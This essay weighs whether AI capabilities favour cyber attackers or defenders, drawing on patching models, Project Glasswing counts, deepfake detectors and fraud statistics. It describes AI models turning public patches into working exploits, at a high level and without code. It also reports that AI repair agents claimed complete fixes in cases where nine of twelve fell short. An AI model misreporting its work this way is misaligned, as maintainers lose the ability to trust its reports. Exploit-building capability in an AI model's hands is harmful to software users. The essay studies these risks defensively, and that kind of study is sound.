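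The equation also assumes that repairs speed up when more targets are open, but a software team can fix only so many flaws a week. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats open flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and a flaw leaves when the team patches it or an attacker exploits it. The more flaws are waiting, the more attacks succeed. In one example, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. Attackers exploit about seven of them if the team has just enough capacity to patch 100 in that time, and 0.3 if it has twice that capacity.

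Yun and colleagues then add AI to a smaller example, in which five flaws arrive per unit of time, the team can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes flaws arrive, attackers work and defenders patch four times as fast, the average queue length stays the same, but exploits rise fourfold, to 8.24 per unit of time. In their introduction, they describe the rise in this case as more than proportional, but their figures show that it is exactly proportional.

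If AI speeds up only the arrival of flaws and the attacks on them, the average queue grows from 42% to 81% of a reference size, and exploits rise more than sixfold, to 13.23. The exact figures are doubtful because in a steady state as many flaws must leave the queue as join it, but 20 arrive while patches and exploits together remove fewer than 16. The direction is still believable, since a team working at its old pace will fall behind if flaws arrive four times as fast.

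An equal speed-up can look much worse if attackers attract other attackers, for instance by sharing a working exploit. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting the number of attackers on each open flaw grow. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if defenders discover flaws, and clear the queue of discovered flaws, faster than attackers multiply. In the paper's starting example, the number of attackers grows at a net rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and clear them at 0.20, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the attackers' net growth rate to 0.55 but the discovery rate to only 0.50, so the average is no longer finite.

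This is less alarming than it sounds, because most flaws still suffer a limited number of exploits, and a few that stay hidden for very long raise the average. The "doubling" is also somewhat unfair to defenders, because it doubles the rate at which attackers recruit others but not the rate at which they finish and move on, so their net growth more than triples. In a second version of the model, interest in a flaw fades with time, and the number of attackers cannot grow forever. Still, the example shows that faster patching does little for defenders who are slow to discover what needs a patch.

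Landolt and colleagues give perhaps the most practical reason why equal help to attackers and defenders may not cancel out. In their calculation, AI helps defenders find a flaw and write and test the patch, but users still take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers have no comparable wait. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders hardly benefit. If k is limited mainly by installation time, better AI does little to raise it until AI also changes how updates reach people.

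### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats an attack as a single step, but many attacks have several stages, and defenders may need to block only one. It is also too optimistic because it omits three other factors.

Attackers learn from fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a case in which Microsoft announced a patch for a flaw in its file-sharing software, SharePoint, that nobody was thought to be exploiting. Days later, Chinese state hackers began attacking through a similar flaw that was still open. The patch may have helped them find it. In the experiment by Heldt and colleagues, AI defenders submitted changes to a program's code in 117 rounds, and the AI attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit had stopped working, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. However, many of the rounds came from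 the same sessions, and the attacker had an unusually good view of the defence. A higher r could represent this learning, but r would have to rise each time defenders acted, and the equation keeps it constant.

Targets also differ in how quickly they are repaired. If every computer has a k of 0.5 and none reopen, only 0.2% are open after a year. If half have a k of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but 44% are open after a year, nearly all of them in the slow half. Real repair times look more like the second example. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long delays were much more common than a single constant rate would produce.

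Attackers can also target the half that is slow to patch. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists the freedom to choose targets as one of attackers' advantages, and notes that small organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented people. If attackers go after the computers that are still open, the harm falls by less than s(t) does. For example, a gang that can attack only 50 companies a month loses little when the number of open ones falls from 10,000 to 900.

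Finally, the model does not account for attacks so destructive that a single success would be a disaster. Suppose the share of targets that are open falls from 100% to 9%. A thief who makes the same number of attempts will have 91% fewer successes, but an attacker who needs only one success and tries 20 targets at random still has about an 85% chance of finding one open. To get that chance below 10%, defenders would have to reduce the open share to about 0.5%, and further still if the attacker can tell in advance which targets are open.

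## Software vulnerabilities

Software is closest to the model's quick case because fixes are usually cheap and spread fast. Even so, software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as a way into organisations' computers. Verizon, an American telecoms company that studies security incidents every year, found that attackers exploited a flaw in 31% of the latest cases and used stolen credentials in 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

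Patching can fall short if attackers find new flaws as fast as defenders fix old ones, or if the fixes reach users too late.

### From discovery to installation

Someone has to find a software flaw before anyone can exploit or patch it. Claude Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that forges certificates, the digital documents that browsers check before they trust a website. A criminal with a forged certificate could run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

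Next, a person checks that the flaw is real. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, six outside security firms do most of this work for open-source projects. They reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic says this step limits the pace of the whole programme. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those reviewed.

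After a flaw is reported, the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, write a fix. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported to them. That average presumably covers only finished fixes, so the true average is probably much longer.

By convention, someone who finds a software flaw keeps the details private for 90 days after discovering it. If a fix comes out in that time, they keep the details private until about 45 days after the fix instead. Many published flaws get a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and security professionals call the flaws themselves CVEs.

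Finally, the owner of each computer installs the fix. Browsers and phones do this mostly automatically, but companies usually test a fix before installing it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* cites the security firm Tuskira's estimate that testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages and longer for code built into devices. Tuskira estimates that the whole path from the private report to an installed fix takes three to five months. One flaw may also need many fixes. For example, a flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing program, can turn up in eighteen or more other packages that include its code.

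If Tuskira's rough estimate is right, k in the model is between 0.2 and 0.33 a month for company software, compared with 0.5 in the quick case. This range applies only to flaws that somebody eventually fixes.

### Whether repair uses up the supply of flaws

Fixing a flaw does little good if attackers can easily find another one like it. Researchers have argued about whether fixing flaws makes the remaining ones scarcer since at least 2004, when Eric Rescorla examined public records and found no clear sign that it did. He doubted that searching for flaws was worthwhile, since every announcement also helps attackers. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied in 2006 with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Reports of flaws in its original code did decline over seven and a half years, but slowly, and the median flaw in that code survived for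 at least 2.6 years.

In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits for zero-days, flaws for which no fix is yet available. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Over a year, outsiders independently found only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. At that rate, defenders and attackers would mostly find different flaws, as in the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, so fixing a hundred would hardly affect an attacker's collection.

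All three studies looked at human searchers, and AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update for July fixed 622 flaws, about three times the record set in June.

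These totals don't show whether the supply of flaws is running low, because better searching would raise them either way. Repeated searches of the same code are more informative. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). Fourteen were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. Mythos Preview then produced the 271 fixes in a later version, so Opus 4.6 had evidently missed most of the flaws.

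Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison that Anthropic has since run. Anthropic gave nine models old versions of four open-source projects containing 21 known logic bugs, places where a program breaks a rule its designers took for granted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The training data of some newer models included the older bugs. But of the nine bugs that no model recognised, these three still found zero, one and five respectively, so a newer model may find bugs in code where an older one found none.

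The same tests also provide some evidence that the supply is limited. The models came across 316 other bugs, of which the projects' developers already knew about or had fixed 189, or 60%. The code was old, so the developers had had years to find these bugs, and the figure is not comparable with RAND's. Duplicates are also increasing in Project Glasswing. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, counts about 1,650 duplicates among the 7,349 findings on Anthropic's public list, up from two duplicates two months earlier. VulnCheck thinks findings are waiting so long that somebody else reports them first, though some of the duplicates may be Claude's own repeats.

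Developers can also run a released model on their own code. If they mostly find the flaws that attackers using the same model would have found, each round of fixes leaves fewer flaws for that model to find, even if a better model could still find plenty. The model then becomes less useful to attackers, though new code adds flaws and attackers can spend more on the search.

### Findings and fixes in Project Glasswing

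The supply of vulnerabilities shrinks only if people fix the ones they find, and so far they are finding them faster than they fix them. The next table compares Anthropic's counts for open-source software in May and November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
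| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about three fixes a day. The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% to 12%, while the number of flaws without one tripled. Some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, so the actual number of fixes is somewhat higher.

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity is much harsher. He counts only 217 fixes, just 15 more than two months earlier, and calls the result a "staggering failure". His figures come from Anthropic's public list, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches, publishing the details of a flaw only after its disclosure period ends. Over roughly the same two months, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629, so the public list is a poor guide to how fast maintainers are working. Garrity is right that the two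 counts don't match, as he had already noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and outsiders cannot check the larger one.

His doubts about the quality of the findings are harder to dismiss. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had gone through 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities. He confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl had probably had more scrutiny than most projects, but if Stenberg's experience is typical, a good part of the backlog isn't worth fixing, and the 12% would understate how well maintainers are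 doing on the flaws that matter.

How easily flaws are patched also depends on how the people maintaining the code are organised. When Anthropic released a tool for companies to scan their own code, the companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They employ the people who write the fixes, so they don't need to persuade a volunteer to read a report. Open-source code is harder to repair because many people depend on it and few are paid to maintain it.

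### Whether AI can do the repairs

The backlog would matter less if AI could write fixes as quickly as it finds flaws. Heldt and colleagues tested this by having AI agents both attack and repair 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 built a working attack for 201 and a working repair for 178. Claude Opus 4.7 managed 167 attacks and 120 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair than attack, with 175 repairs and 161 attacks, though the difference may be chance. All three models repaired most of the flaws, but a repair passed if it stopped the original attack, which is a fairly weak test.

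For five programs whose flaws were not public, the researchers also required a repair to leave the program working. Average scores were higher for repair in two of the programs and for attack in the other three. In two of those three, every system scored zero for repair. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 for attack and 0.32 for repair on a scale from zero to one. Attack and repair had different scoring rules, so their scores are only roughly comparable. In two separate sets of cryptographic problems, the agents did better at repair.

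The agents then took turns on the same code, and attackers won 115 of 117 rounds. A round also counted as an attacker's win if the defender's new code failed to build or broke something, so most of the 115 wins may have come from bad repairs rather than clever attacks. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. The experiment is better evidence that the agents rarely produced a fully satisfactory repair than that attackers can get around good ones.

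Agents also overrated their own work. On the nonpublic programs, they reported a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, but nine of those repairs fell short of full marks. A maintainer who gets a fix from an AI agent still has to check it, and maintainers have no time to do so. Checking is easier for attackers, because an exploit either works or fails and needs to work only once.

### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

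Defenders who fix flaws one at a time cannot tell how many remain. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in some specified way. Experts can write these proofs by hand, but doing so takes years, so very little software has one.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, as РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports. They started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on many inputs to see whether it crashes but cannot try every input. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements and proved that, under certain conditions, 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so people did not have to trust Claude to get them right. Where Claude found a bug, it corrected the code and wrote a proof for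 the new version. Ordinary testing had missed one bug in an image decoder, which appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory.

A proof of this kind does very well on completeness and durability because it covers every input within its limits, and a more capable model can't find a crash that a correct proof has ruled out. It is also the clearest way for defenders to break the pattern where each new model finds vulnerabilities the last one missed.

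The proofs still apply only to simple programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and office computers use other processors. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that somebody also has to specify what a program should do before anyone can prove that it does it, and designers can't foresee every way people will use a program. It is relatively easy to specify that a program shouldn't crash, but much harder to list everything a bank's website should refuse to do.

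A proof also depends on the software underneath it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests on a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The tests found a memory flaw in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof. The program needed this runtime to work. The runtime is a much smaller area to defend than the whole library, but attackers can still look for flaws there.

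Verification could eventually eliminate whole classes of flaws in the most important shared code. But it won't protect a machine until the owner installs the verified library, as with any other update.

### Whether fixes arrive in time

An n-day is a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on some systems, where n is the number of days since it became known. Defenders have already done the hard work of developing a fix, so the outcome depends on whether users get it before attackers build an exploit.

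Open-source developers work in public, so a fix often appears in the shared code before users can install it. Anyone can read the fix and work out the vulnerability. The time between the fix appearing in the code and reaching users is called the patch gap, and during it even someone who installs every update on the first day is exposed.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of how well an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, can use this gap. Epoch AI gave the model only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The attack had to read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a web page, without the visitor clicking or downloading anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt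 took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work.

The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including the offline test environment and earlier trials. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that, but only once, and could share the results with others.

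The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, so the next six versions may resist attack better than these did. But the result is more worrying than if the model had only needed to read a fix, because it also had to detect that its first attack was not enough and find a way to complete it.

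Epoch spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and all of them failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 had built a working attack on out-of-date copies of Chrome. Still, the difference between the browsers suggests that several layers of protection can make a patch gap much less dangerous.

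Closed models had shown the same ability a few months earlier. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. GLM-5.3 succeeded six out of six times, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Anthropic counted individual patches, while Epoch let the model look for any usable fix in a given version, which is closer to what an attacker would do. Mythos Preview also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. Keeping code private therefore gives only limited protection against the strongest models. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can also build attacks from patches to software with private source code.

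An attacker who has built an exploit still has to find targets, get people to visit the page and avoid detection. But according to Anthropic, building the exploit was the step that most often held attackers back, because few people had the skill.

Developers can shorten the patch gap by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and by shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. That is fast for the industry but slower than GLM-5.3, which took two days at most.

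### What attackers have done so far

If AI has made exploits cheap to develop, attacks should be increasing. The evidence from 2026 can look reassuring or alarming, depending on what one counts.

Attackers exploit very few disclosed flaws. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) uses a broader count and found 495 newly exploited flaws of any age in the first half of the year. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Of the 1,061 flaws found with AI that VulnCheck examined, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. By November, they had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

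These rates are low partly because a gang with one reliable way into a popular product doesn't need fifty more, and because most flaws are in programs that few people run or are awkward to exploit. Some flaws may also have gone unexploited because defenders fixed them in time. The rates count flaws rather than victims, and a single flaw in a widely used product can let attackers into thousands of companies.

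However, Google's researchers also recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Flaws that Google considers high-risk went from 28 in a year to 75 in eight months, so their monthly rate roughly quadrupled. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. The researchers suggest that most of the overall growth came from n-days, and that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements.

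An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups within a week. AI had helped the defenders by finding the flaw, but attackers also learned where to look from the announcement.

There is also some direct evidence of attackers using AI for zero-days. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (May 2026), Google described the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

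The evidence that attackers have sped up is mixed. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in earlier years, and the share that they exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. So the lower median does not come from more attacks in the first few weeks, where one would expect AI to make the most difference.

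Both sets of data end too early to settle the matter. VulnCheck's report ends in June and Google's in August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Criminals may also take months to adopt a new tool, and investigators take time to notice. The figures therefore mostly describe a period before attackers had an open-weight model that could do what Epoch's experiment showed. The low rate of exploitation is a good reason not to panic about every new flaw, but it is weak evidence that the rate will stay the same, particularly as the number of serious flaws under attack was already climbing.

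### Owners who patch late

The last step, in which thousands of separate organisations fix their own systems, has been getting slower. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so owners have most reason to fix these. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only completed fixes, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

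According to the figures in Security Point Break (2026), owners repaired 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, so laziness alone does not explain the backlog. The number of instances that needed attention grew faster, by nearly 80%, from 296 million to 527 million. Verizon describes this as "a treadmill picking up speed", a phrase repeated in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* by Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied more than a billion records for the study.

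CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days. That makes sense when attackers can attack within four, but rushing a fix is risky. A fix may change a program's timing, reject data that the program used to accept, or force the owner to upgrade several other programs. In January 2018 Intel told customers to stop installing its fix for a serious processor flaw because computers were restarting unexpectedly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. That update contained data for detecting attacks and did not repair a flaw, but such failures make IT managers wary of skipping tests. A hospital may reasonably delay a fix, accepting the risk of an attack next month to avoid a possible outage tonight.

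Tuskira suggests that owners should be more selective about which servers they patch urgently. In its example, a company has 1,200 servers running nginx, a program that delivers web pages, and learns of a critical flaw. Only some of the servers use the faulty part of the program, and fewer still are open to the internet. After checking these and a few other conditions, the company finds three servers that need an emergency fix. The rest can go through normal testing. This is sensible, but it requires a company to know what it runs and how it is set up, and organisations that patch late often lack this knowledge.

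Some owners never install the fixes. In 148 of VulnCheck's 495 cases (30%), the flaw had been public for more than a year when the first evidence of exploitation appeared, and in 55 of those, for more than four years. Attackers would not bother with such old flaws if nearly everyone had patched them.

### Which part of the value decays

A particular exploit against well-maintained software loses most of its value within weeks. The flaws that GLM-5.3 identified in Firefox's public code were already being fixed, and most people's browsers will have installed the updates automatically.

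A released model's ability to find unknown flaws should lose value more slowly. Developers can search with the same model or a better one, and proofs may permanently remove some kinds of flaw from shared code. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects software to become harder to exploit than ever once developers use such models routinely, but warns of a dangerous period before then. The length of that period depends mostly on how quickly people can check and write fixes. Project Glasswing has had seven new reports for every fix since May, and at that pace the period would never end for open-source maintainers.

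The ability to turn fixes into exploits is more durable, because every new fix gives attackers more material to work with. Defenders add to that material when they get better at finding flaws. When Microsoft repairs 622 flaws in a month, attackers can study each of those repairs, and they can use a model downloaded in August to study patches released the following year. More patching doesn't remove this ability, so defenders can only reduce its value, by getting each fix to users before an attacker has finished an exploit.

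A model's offensive value lasts longest against computers that nobody updates, such as old routers whose makers have stopped supporting them, forgotten servers, and many industrial controllers. Their flaws are public, fixes exist or could once have been made, and a cheap model can now write attacks that used to require an expert. For these machines, k is close to zero, and the model's offensive value will fall only when the owners replace them.

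## Fraud detection and identity checks

Old routers stay open to attack because each owner has to fix their own, and many never do. A bank can update its fraud filter without waiting for other owners, but fraudsters see which attempts go through and adjust.

### How a bank decides which payments to stop

When a customer makes a payment, the bank uses a statistical model to score how likely it is to be fraudulent. The score depends on factors such as the amount, the device, whether the customer has paid this recipient before and how new the recipient's account is. The bank lets low-scoring payments through and blocks those with very high scores. For payments in between, it may ask for another proof of identity or phone the customer. Online platforms score new accounts and adverts in much the same way.

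The bank trains the model on past payments that it knows to be honest or fraudulent, and retrains it as customers report new frauds. The owner of a stolen card will probably notice a strange purchase within weeks. Victims of a fake investment can take years to realise they were defrauded, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects figures from British banks. For that kind of fraud, even a newly retrained model reflects what criminals were doing some time ago.

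The bank must also decide how high a score has to be before it stops a payment. Suppose customers make a million payments a day and 100 of them are fraudulent. A filter that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly stops 0.1% of honest payments will stop 90 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments. If the bank lowers the threshold, it might catch 95% of the frauds but stop 0.5% of honest payments. It would then stop five more frauds a day, along with about 4,000 more honest payments. Many banks would rather refund the five victims than inconvenience that many customers, so they let through some fraud that the filter could have stopped.

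Fraudsters can find the amount that triggers a block by trial and error. A stolen card that fails at £400 may work at £40. In Britain the average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, so criminals now have to defraud many more people to steal the same amount. The number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses per case partly to extra security checks.

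In the decay model, banks close gaps in a fraud filter quickly, and fraudsters reopen them quickly. Suppose a bank takes a month on average to close a gap (k = 1) and fraudsters take two months to find a way around the fix (r = 0.5). A third of the gaps will then be open at any time, however long the bank keeps retraining the filter. If it stops, all of them will eventually be open.

### Detecting a fake or making it useless

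In 2019 criminals phoned the head of a British energy company using a synthetic copy of his boss's voice, and he sent them about $243,000. A company could install software to detect synthetic voices, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the software might require surveillance of calls and a lot of computing power, and would sometimes flag ordinary conversations. The company would also have to keep updating the software as voice cloning improved.

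A company could protect itself against voice clones by telling staff to call the boss back, on a number they already have, before sending any money. The quality of the clone then matters much less, because staff aren't relying on the voice to identify the caller. Criminals could still tamper with the company's phone list, or make the boss sound so angry and rushed that an employee skips the call. A better clone could make that pressure more convincing, so the rule protects only a company whose staff follow it.

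A cryptographic login, such as a passkey, replaces a password that a criminal could steal. The customer's phone holds a secret key and uses it to answer a fresh challenge from the bank's website. The customer never sees the key, so they can't read it out to a caller, and the phone will not answer a fake site at a different address. Delaying a payment removes the urgency that many scams depend on, but it is a weaker measure because it helps only if the victim uses the time to check.

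One-time passcodes are one check that criminals have learned to get around. The bank sends a code to the customer's phone, and the customer enters it to approve a purchase, which is meant to prove that the customer is present. UK Finance reports that criminals persuade people to reveal these codes, then use them to buy things or to add the stolen card to a digital wallet. This works because anyone who knows the code can enter it.

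A platform trying to filter out machine-written news has no simple equivalent of calling back, so it may have to rely on a detector. Grover, which could both generate and detect fake news, shows how such a detector works and why it needs renewal. A language model picks each word from a list of candidates, some more probable than others. When it samples from the whole list, it sometimes picks an odd word, and the text gradually drifts away from how people write. Restricting it to the likelier words avoids this but leaves out the rare choices that human writers make. Both methods leave statistical traces, which are hardest to find at a setting between the two.

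In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tested detectors of machine-written news in the settings hardest for them. Grover distinguished the generator's articles from human-written ones 92% of the time after training on 5,000 examples from that generator. With only a few examples, its accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance. Adding articles from a weaker version of the generator raised this to about 78%. Accuracy was below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector and above 98% when it was smaller.

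A platform is therefore very poor at detecting an unfamiliar generator's output at first and improves as it collects examples. An attacker can undo some of that improvement by running the output through a detector and keeping only what passes. Shevlane and Dafoe describe another experiment in which Grover's developers did this with its articles. The articles that passed were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

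### How detectors cope with newer fakes

Later tests found a similar pattern in synthetic audio, images and video. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, mostly on social media. The 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images came from 88 websites. The paper measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

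The table follows the freely available detector that did best in each medium after retraining.

| Medium | AUC on the older test data | AUC on 2024 material | AUC after retraining on 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a trained human analyst would get at least 90% right. The test material was probably harder than average, since people tended to submit what they couldn't judge for themselves. The audio score may be too high, though, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips. Retraining clearly helped, but the retrained detectors were tested on fakes from the same year as their new training data, so their scores are weak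 evidence of how they would do on fakes from the following year.

A video test from September 2026 suggests detectors would need retraining again. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 short clips of people speaking in public. They tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. Two that had scored 0.94 and 0.92 on an earlier test fell to 0.50 and 0.63, and the best of the nine reached only 0.70.

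Shykula and colleagues then retrained one detector on clips from a single newer generator, HunyuanVideo. The detector's AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators tested, none of which it had trained on, but stayed at about 0.70 on the fourth, Kling. Training on clips from a different generator hardly changed the average, and using clips from a third lowered it. So a defender can recover much of the loss with a fairly small update, but may not know in advance which examples to use.

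A generator's age alone does not make its fakes hard to detect. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) compared 21 generators from 2016 to 2024 and found that a detector's confidence scores became unreliable for generators whose output it was bad at recognising. After accounting for this, it found no clear difference by generator age. Twenty-one is a small sample, but the result fits the HunyuanVideo experiment, in which training a detector on one new generator also helped it detect output from several others. Newer detection methods also narrow the gap. In *VAE Rhythm* (2026), the CaDet detector averaged 0.83 on the four commercial generators from DF26 and three more models from 2026.

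Defenders are doing best with audio. In October 2026 the benchmark company Podonos published results for 28 systems on 4,524 short English clips, half of them synthetic. Thirteen systems were right at least 95% of the time, compared with two of eight in May. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that the leading system made three errors. They work for the company that makes it, but Podonos kept the correct answers secret. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, little better than guessing, which Selvarajan and colleagues attribute to old training data. A small company that relies on a free detector may therefore have almost no protection, while a bank that pays for a current one is much better protected.

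The same results show the trade-off between missing fraud and blocking customers. Hive's detector flagged only 2.4% of real speech but missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender's missed only 3.6% of the fakes among the files it accepted, but flagged 53.7% of the real speech. A call centre could hardly use a detector that flags about half of honest callers.

The test results don't justify expecting 99% accuracy on a bank's phone lines. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that sound like phone calls, but has not yet published results for them. The real speech came from three well-known public collections, which may make it easier to recognise than a stranger's call from a railway station. The test also doesn't include an attacker who keeps altering a clip until it passes. Even a simple change may help the attacker. Chandra and colleagues found that background music cut the accuracy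 of retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

### Chip cards and displacement

Payment cards offer a longer record of what happens after a change of procedure. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies the stripe has a working card. A chip uses a secret key, which never leaves the chip, to calculate a new code for each payment, so a code copied from one payment is useless for the next. British banks moved to chip cards in the mid-2000s, and UK Finance credits chips, in Britain and later abroad, with a long decline in counterfeit card fraud since 2008.

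| British card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards: losses | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Counterfeit cards: cases | 108,597 | 18,477 |
| Remote purchases: losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchases: cases | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 |
| All card fraud: losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |

Counterfeiting cards is still slightly profitable because criminals use the copies in countries that have machines that read only the magnetic stripe. Chips don't prevent fraud in remote purchases, where the buyer types the card number into a website or reads it out over the phone. Cases of remote purchase fraud have more than doubled since 2016.

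Displacement happens when attackers move from a hardened target to a softer one. Here it could mean that criminals stopped copying cards and started using stolen numbers online, or that they took their copies to countries without chip readers. The British figures are consistent with displacement but don't prove it. They begin about ten years after the chips arrived, so they leave out the period when most of the displacement would have happened. Since 2016 the rise in remote cases has been almost 20 times the fall in counterfeit cases, so former counterfeiters cannot account for most of the rise. People also shop online far more than they used to, and hackers steal card details from retailers in bulk.

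Displacement did not cancel out the benefit of the chips and later checks, at least in these years. Total card losses fell slightly while people spent much more by card, so fraud as a share of spending fell by about a third. Attackers who moved to remote purchase fraud also got less from each victim, with losses falling from about £300 a case to £132.

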